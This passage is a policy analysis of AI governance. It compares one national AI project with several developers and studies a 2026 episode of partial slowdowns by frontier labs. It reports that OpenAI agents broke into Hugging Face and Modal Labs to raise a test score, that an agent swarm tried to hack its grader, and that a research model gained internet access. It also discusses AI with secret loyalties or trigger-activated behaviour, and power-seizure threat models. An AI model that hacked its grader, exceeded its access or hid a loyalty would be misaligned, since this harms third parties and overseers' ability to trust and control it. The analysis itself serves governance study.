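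Forethought argues that China might respond to a centralised American project by centralising too, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan. It also argues that an American government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead.

Some supporters reply that rising costs will force centralisation anyway, so it is better to design a good project early. Forethought answers that higher costs would mean fewer projects, but not necessarily only one. If the revenue from advanced AI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

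### How one project could enable a seizure of power

Taking over one country requires much less than dominating the world. The people who control the project would have to overcome only their own country's courts, legislature, police and army, and some officials might be on their side. Forethought describes three ways a single project would make a takeover easier.

First, the project would have sole access to the best systems, with no competitor pushing it to sell them. It could use its newest systems internally while courts, newspapers and opposition parties relied on much weaker ones.

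Second, a merger leaves fewer outsiders who could expose a secret loyalty in the AI. Such a system might give slightly slanted advice for years, or behave normally until it received a certain instruction. If each of four rival laboratories had an independent 30 per cent chance of discovering the loyalty, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one of them did. But rivals can help only if they can test the system, and a company in a hurry may skip the internal checks that would have caught the problem.

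Third, the project would be closer to the government. A president has limited time and can work much more closely with one project than with six. The project would gain access to government resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. A company director planning a coup would normally have to fear the government, and a president planning one would need several companies to cooperate. With one integrated project, a small group might control both the project and the government.

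Good design could reduce these dangers. Forethought suggests limiting the project to pre-training and safety testing, and requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The law could also forbid it to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media. But these safeguards depend on policy, and once the project is very powerful, its leaders may be able to change that policy more easily than they could eliminate a rival laboratory.

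Forethought tentatively concludes that one project would probably be worse than several because it would concentrate power. It is much more confident that nobody should be sure either way, and it thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several.

The choice between merging and adding developers depends most on whether a government can regulate and secure several laboratories at once. If it cannot, the least careful laboratory sets the risk for everyone, and a merger looks better. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government revoked foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, then later lifted both restrictions. This suggests that a government can stop several companies without owning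 them, but it does not show that a government can judge well when to do so.

Whether a proposal is worth supporting also depends on how likely advanced AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance that this causes a catastrophe below 10 per cent. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent, and thinks a single project would halve it, could reasonably accept a considerable risk of a coup to get that reduction.

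### Why a national race may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman describe a further problem with a single project intended to win a race to superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to protect themselves. But if those assumptions are true, the race could end in war, loss of control of the system or a seizure of power at home.

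War would be hard to rule out. A threatened rival could attack data centres or chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The rival might not attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but the case for racing assumes that it does. The leader could try to keep its project secret, but projects of this size are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity, equipment and staff. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

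Better security doesn't remove this danger. If it keeps spies out of the project, the rival can no longer keep up by stealing the project's work, so it has a stronger reason to attack.

A race also makes it more likely that the people running a country's AI project will seize power at home, because it rewards speed and secrecy, which leave little room for public oversight. This could happen even if the country wins the race and entered it to protect its democracy.

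Katzke and Futerman show why a state might race to build superintelligence despite the risk of losing control of it. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. It will then go ahead. But if an agreement with inspections could lower the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent, holding back would be safer.

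They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other races. In the version of their example that fits this definition, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. The worked example based on RAND's model required 64 per cent, because mutual restraint offered a smaller advantage in that example. If both states expect a race to be worse, each needs less confidence that the other will hold back.

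The argument is weaker against a government that only wants better AI than its rivals. It would also be weaker if the leader could finish before its rivals understood what was happening, or if states could not verify an agreement. Katzke and Futerman expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, but they concede that better algorithms could make verification harder. That concession matters more now than it did in 2024 because of Anthropic's disclosure about its small training runs.

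### A joint project of middle powers

Other proposals would add a developer. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China build frontier models together. It argues that these countries will otherwise have to depend on foreign systems or fall behind economically and militarily. The American withdrawal of Mythos and Fable in June 2026 shows that the worry about dependence is realistic. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

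The economic case for pooling is that countries can share the cost of training a model, even though each still needs to run it for itself. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI site that does not represent the organisation's official view, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. The post cites the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as evidence that countries can cooperate on such a scale.

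A new project would affect the two risks differently depending on whether it reached the frontier or followed behind it. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028. The European Union has committed over €20 billion to AI computing, so a partnership could probably afford one frontier model. But leading laboratories may pay for several training runs and clusters each year.

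Staying at the frontier would be much harder. If €20 billion lasted four or five years, it would provide about $5 billion a year, an eighth of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure. The formula for a follower's lag puts the partnership about nine months behind at that level of funding, and further behind each year if the leaders' spending keeps growing. The gap could be smaller, since part of Anthropic's spending goes on serving customers. But the best open-weight model was only about three months behind in December 2026, so the partnership might spend billions on models worse than those it could download.

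Five European "gigafactories" are due to have over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski note that SpaceXAI, which had the least compute of the five frontier developers in late 2025, already has about 550,000 chips at one site. The European chips would also be imported, mostly from American companies, so the US government could delay or stop the project.

Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about recruiting staff, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure includes people who grew up in France or India and now work in California. It counts the researchers a project could try to recruit and doesn't estimate how many would move.

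National programmes give little reason to expect a new frontier developer. Woodward and Rogoyski find that no country except the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

The most likely result is therefore a follower, which would add just under two percentage points to the chance of a misjudged release in the table and do little to restrain the leader. A developer that reached the frontier would matter more, especially if it were in a separate country. If the American government took control of the country's AI laboratories, adding a third competitor to the United States and China would reduce the chance of a large lead from 49 to 34 per cent on the same assumptions.

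Abecassis and colleagues reject following as a strategy. They expect security agencies to block the release of the most capable open-weight models, and they think followers lose the revenue needed to catch up. If they are right about open weights, a follower's own models become more valuable, but the follower also falls further behind.

A new project could reach the frontier if progress came to depend more on new ideas than on compute. Anthropic's relatively small training runs make this possible, but the project would have to recruit people who know Anthropic's methods or find its own cheap approach.

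Middle powers can also restrain the leaders without building a frontier model. Winter-Levy argues that control of a scarce part of the supply chain is useful in almost every plausible future, and most useful when a few companies pull ahead. The Dutch firm ASML, for example, dominates the market for machines that print advanced chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can preserve some choice. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, suggests that these countries could also evaluate models independently and verify agreements between the great powers. This would add checks on the leaders without adding another developer that could release a dangerous model.

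### Rules that change the count

**Licences** can reduce the number of actors able to take a step alone without changing the number of competitors. Forethought suggests that a central body should have to approve the training of any significantly more capable system. A rule that covered every model above a fixed capability would burden more small developers each year, so licences for only frontier training and irreversible releases look better than broad ones. Even these licences would look like a bad idea if the regulator relied on the laboratories' own tests or gave permission only to a favoured company. Favouring one company would create something close to a single national project.

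**Compute limits** restrain the biggest developers and leave smaller ones free, which narrows leads and brings more developers close to the frontier. They are therefore more useful for preventing domination than for preventing a reckless release. But if the leader's main advantage is secret methods, a limit could protect its lead, because rivals could no longer use more compute to make up for worse methods. A fixed limit also weakens quickly as algorithms improve. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two to hold capability at the same level.

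**Sharing rules** would help followers catch up with the leader. Forethought suggests making the leader sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. In the worked example of a follower with a fixed budget, the leader's effective compute grows 14.4 times a year, so a tenfold difference equals about ten months of progress and a threefold difference about five. Chinese models have recently lagged by less than ten months, so the tenfold rule would have little effect unless the leader pulled further ahead. The rule is useful as insurance against a runaway lead, but any buyer could leak or release the weights, so it could do more harm than good if the buyers had poor security.

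**Export controls** on chips reduce the number of foreign developers that can train frontier models, which tends to lengthen the American lead. They do much less to stop the release of models that already exist. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the rule gave 18 close allies preferential access and limited how much computing power most other countries could import. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect.

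The June 2026 order against Anthropic went further, because it controlled access to a running service. Such an order denies foreigners the use of a model, but it does not stop them building their own and may encourage them to. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and kept the ability to cut off the service afterwards. Europe, Russia and China all paid for systems of their own. Export controls reduce the number of developers only if the excluded countries cannot build a substitute, and may eventually increase the number if they can.

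**Restrictions on open-weight models** seem the most direct way to reduce unilateralist risk, but their effect depends on whom they bind. In November 2026 the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They warned that an American company can build such a model into its products under another name, and that the model is then hard to trace and may take months to replace.

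The chairs also conclude in the report that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. In September an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai (Zhipu in the report) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. An attacker can remove the Z.ai model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. Epoch AI's estimate of the Chinese lag is a little longer, at six to seven months.

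A model can be dangerous without being near the frontier. Over a few days in late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek ranks only joint ninth among the 13 developers whose best model scores 30 points or more.

The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building an American open-weight alternative (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). A bill with a similar aim, which advanced in Congress in September, would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

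Neither measure would stop a Chinese developer from releasing a model or a criminal from downloading it. The American alternative would add at least one more developer able to release a dangerous model. These proposals may still reduce hidden dependence on Chinese software, which is a reasonable aim, but they would probably not lower the risk of a dangerous release and might raise it slightly.

A complete ban on using Chinese open weights in the United States would also put defenders at a disadvantage, because banks and hospitals would obey it while foreign attackers would ignore it. When reports of possible restrictions appeared in July 2026, a group of companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

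The verdict would reverse if Chinese developers needed revenue from American customers to fund their next models, because losing it could then reduce the number of future releases. The House report is evidence against this, since it describes developers that survive heavy losses with state money and subsidised compute. An agreement in which China also restricted its most dangerous releases would be much more likely to reduce the risk, because it would bind the developers who decide whether to publish the weights.

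## A worked case: the partial slowdown of 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies came closer than before to joint restraint. Between July and the end of November, their employees signed a statement, their chief executives endorsed a slowdown, and OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work. Cottier and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that such a small group of developers might find it easier to coordinate, and these events are the best test of that idea so far. The questions for each event are who could have gone ahead, who did, how much of a lead anyone gave up, and whether outsiders could check.

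### The July statement and the Hugging Face incident

In June, Anthropic had set out its conditions for a pause. All the leading laboratories would have to take part, with a credible way to show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine.

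In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that automated AI research might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole frontier, rather than asking their employers to stop. A later copy has 1,386 signatories, including OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who commented that pacing works only if countries do it together.

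Some signatories could have slowed their own companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. If they meant what they signed, their companies would prefer to hold back as long as the others do. But staff at a company that planned to race could also have signed, because that company would want its rivals to slow down. The statement didn't commit any company to slowing down, so no company lost any of its lead by it, and outsiders had no restraint to verify.

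A reason to slow down emerged the same month. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. The agents acted without human direction, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Amodei later described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

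Nobody at OpenAI chose this attack, so it counts as an accident rather than a case of the unilateralist's curse. Amodei wrote that similar, less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. If laboratories have similar accidents because they use similar methods, merging the laboratories would prevent fewer accidents than fixing the methods.

By 30 July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the breach forced the company to pause its model training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a further two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which Axios covered in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). Anthropic and Google could have kept training during both pauses, and neither pause depended on their stopping. The August pause delayed only part of OpenAI's training, by at most two weeks, and outsiders had to rely on the company's statements about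 both pauses.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in early September that the industry's temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also wanted serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing.

### The September essay and OpenAI's September pause

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one at OpenAI might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

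1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

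Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. The other two steps depend on other people. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training.

According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and the head of Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed with the proposal by that night. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the industry its chips, had argued against a slowdown two days earlier. Neither Washington nor Beijing took up the proposal.

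The speed of these replies is the best evidence from 2026 that coordination is easier among a small number of developers. Four executives could speak for all three developers at the frontier and for SpaceXAI, so one essay was enough to learn all their positions within a day. To win support from all 13 developers with a model at 30 points or more, Amodei would also have had to persuade seven Chinese companies. But agreeing in public commits an executive to little more than a signature does, and none of the executives had to stop anything that day.

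Eight days later OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, but because of another accident rather than Amodei's essay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and came after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took first place in the public rankings on 22 September, and Google was back in the top three by 30 September. Both companies must have trained those models before OpenAI stopped, so they were probably not exploiting the pause, but they did not delay their launches to match it either. OpenAI gave up 11 days, while the longest recent leads have lasted about three months.

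Outsiders again depended on OpenAI's own account of what it had stopped. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These changes make the next pause easier for OpenAI to carry out, but they don't help rivals check whether it has paused.

### Two declarations without a speed limit

On 29 September, while OpenAI's pause was still running, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on what he calls "super intelligence". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*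 (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." All three frontier developers signed, but the accord did not require any of them to slow down.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Its signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

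The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Google's absence would matter most in a real slowdown, because it is one of the three companies that could take the lead while the other two waited. The Paris Call does not limit the pace of development, so Google gained no such chance by staying out. Shared alerts could still help, because a laboratory that learns how another's agents escaped can check its own systems for the same flaw.

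### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's announcement on 30 November was different because no accident had forced it. The company said it wanted more time to improve the alignment of its next model and the security of the weights, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Over 100 technical employees moved from improving and running models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

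Anthropic's delay placed no obligation on OpenAI or Google, so both could have gone ahead. Anthropic also announced it only after the original start date had passed, so neither company could have matched it from the beginning. Chinese developers could not have caught up during the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, but even six months is far longer than six weeks.

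Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the delay pushed back Anthropic's next model by the full six weeks, it would use up half of a three-month lead.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the real effect is much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small because Anthropic has delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas on existing models and use whatever they find when the run starts in January.

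By a rough calculation, a six-week delay to a new model can set Anthropic's research back by only a few days. If the new model would make research 6 per cent faster than the current one does, receiving it 42 days late loses Anthropic 6 per cent of 42 days of research, or about two and a half days. The loss would be larger if the new model were a much better researcher than the current one, and close to the full 42 days if all research stopped.

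For the same reason, Anthropic's other new commitment may matter more. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It calls this an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. In the table, the first two columns of results are Lifland's. The last is from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same group's model.

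| Waiting period after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day period) |

A laboratory postpones a pretraining run only once, but it would repeat the waiting period with every new model, so the waits add up. They add up slowly, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. If self-improvement took six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, the waits would total 12 weeks.

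These forecasts depend on one model of how AI research will speed up, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. But it still seems right that a laboratory gives up more when it stops using its best model for research than when it starts a training run late.

Outsiders would find the delay hard to verify. Most of Anthropic's training runs in 2026 were small compared with its total use of compute. The next run may be much larger, but the company can use any idle chips for experiments and customers' requests, so a data centre's electricity use would not reveal whether pretraining had begun. Verification would require someone inside the company. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, and outsiders had less than that to rely on during OpenAI's August pause, but a rival still has to trust both the evaluators and the access Anthropic gives them.

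### Who gains from a slowdown, and who should set it

Critics suspect that a slowdown would protect the companies already in front. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that when Amodei proposed a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf accepts that Amodei's worry is sincere, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic.

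Whether the leaders benefit depends on who stops. When one leader stops alone, followers gain on it, so OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay could only weaken the companies that made them. A joint limit, however, can keep the leaders ahead. Amodei presented this as an advantage, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The objection is therefore weak against the companies' actions in 2026 but much stronger against their proposals. Limiting only the most capable models would reduce the problem, since followers could keep catching up until they reached the limit.

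Karpf also objects that companies should not set the pace at all. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's engineers do, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if Anthropic's investors pay them well, they are not independent. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal.

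Amodei's second essay partly addresses this. He wants a law that requires testing and embedded evaluators and lets the government block both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules, and that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits. Lifland supports the power to block models, despite "many huge problems", because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh their own risks.

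No such law exists yet, and the September accord left the companies to police themselves. The pauses are welcome because the only alternative for now is no restraint at all, but we shouldn't count on them to last, since each company can decide on its own to end its pause.

### Developers who are not bound

Any slowdown among American companies leaves Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei tells those who object to any slowdown that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways. These include three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass, one of them on chip security.

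That answer works for a delay of weeks but is less convincing for the slowdown Amodei says he wants. In his first essay, he hoped pacing would gain "an extra year or two". In his second, he put the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A slowdown of a year or two would use up that lead unless chip controls slowed China or China agreed to slow down too. Gould and Bostock add that his concrete proposals would not gain that much time.

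Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race whatever happened, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

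The two men disagree mainly about how much safety work remains. The Americans can risk acting alone if a few months would be enough, but if the work would take ten years, restraint by three American companies cannot solve the problem, even if they keep their promises. The first steps towards cooperation with China have been small. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline that the White House set up with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, which could spread warnings but does not limit what either country builds.

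### Competition law

Even companies that trust one another may not be legally free to agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids business agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly can look like a cartel's agreement to produce less, because customers may get a worse product for the same price.

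On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on these grounds. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies made their agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. The complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and it does not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

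The plaintiffs cite three statements by company executives as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

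AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term, "moat-digging", implies that the companies want protection from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and argues that companies can hold safety talks without an exemption.

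Lawyers disagree about how much cooperation current law allows. One position in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate among invited contributors, is that courts can already tell genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty does harm whatever the courts would eventually decide, because companies avoid cooperation that might be legal. It focuses on a coordinated pause as the most acute form of the problem, and quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". A conditional promise like this is useful for building trust, but it also closely resembles an offer to a competitor.

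A mutual promise to slow down carries the greatest legal risk, though it is the kind of restraint that a small field is supposed to make easier. A company can delay its own training run without consulting anyone, and sharing a warning about an escaped agent is very different from agreeing on the pace of a market. If companies make a mutual promise in public so that others can check it, they also supply the evidence for a lawsuit. A government order would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies can obey the same rule without agreeing with one another. An exemption could also work if it covered only specified safety measures and an official attended the talks.

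### What three developers did and did not prove

The three leaders never paused at the same time. OpenAI's last pause ended on 1 October, at least a month before Anthropic's delay began, and Google announced neither a pause nor a delay. These slowdowns show that a leading developer can slow down briefly on its own without losing its place among the leaders. Anthropic ranked first in the public rankings in late November, during its delay, and OpenAI ranked second less than two months after its September pause. This is mild evidence against the July signatories' fear that competition makes it almost impossible to slow down alone.

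The pauses are only mild evidence that a developer would honour a long one, because the developers gave up little by making them. Suppose a developer that would honour a long pause requiring real sacrifice has a 90 per cent chance of making a short one, and a developer that would break the long pause has an 80 per cent chance. An observer who starts at even odds and then sees a short pause should be only 53 per cent confident that the developer would honour the long one. A company giving up its lead while a rival was visibly catching up would be much stronger evidence.

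The events of 2026 also don't show how much the small number of developers mattered. In the model where any developer can spoil a pause, cutting the field from five to three raises the chance that everyone keeps to it from 42 to 60 per cent. But the leaders may have reacted alike because the Hugging Face incident frightened them all, or because the same people move between their companies. John Schulman, who signed the July statement as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, co-founded OpenAI and later worked at Anthropic. Ten companies run by former colleagues might have responded in much the same way, where three run by strangers might not have.

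In a better test, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would stop the same kind of work on the same dates, for longer than the gap between first and second place. Each would need evaluators who could see the others' training clusters and whom the host company could not dismiss. The companies would also have to stop using their newest models for research, or they would give up only a few days. During a pause of many months, the evaluators would have to work faster as time went on, because in Gan's model a developer that secretly restarts needs less and less time to catch up.
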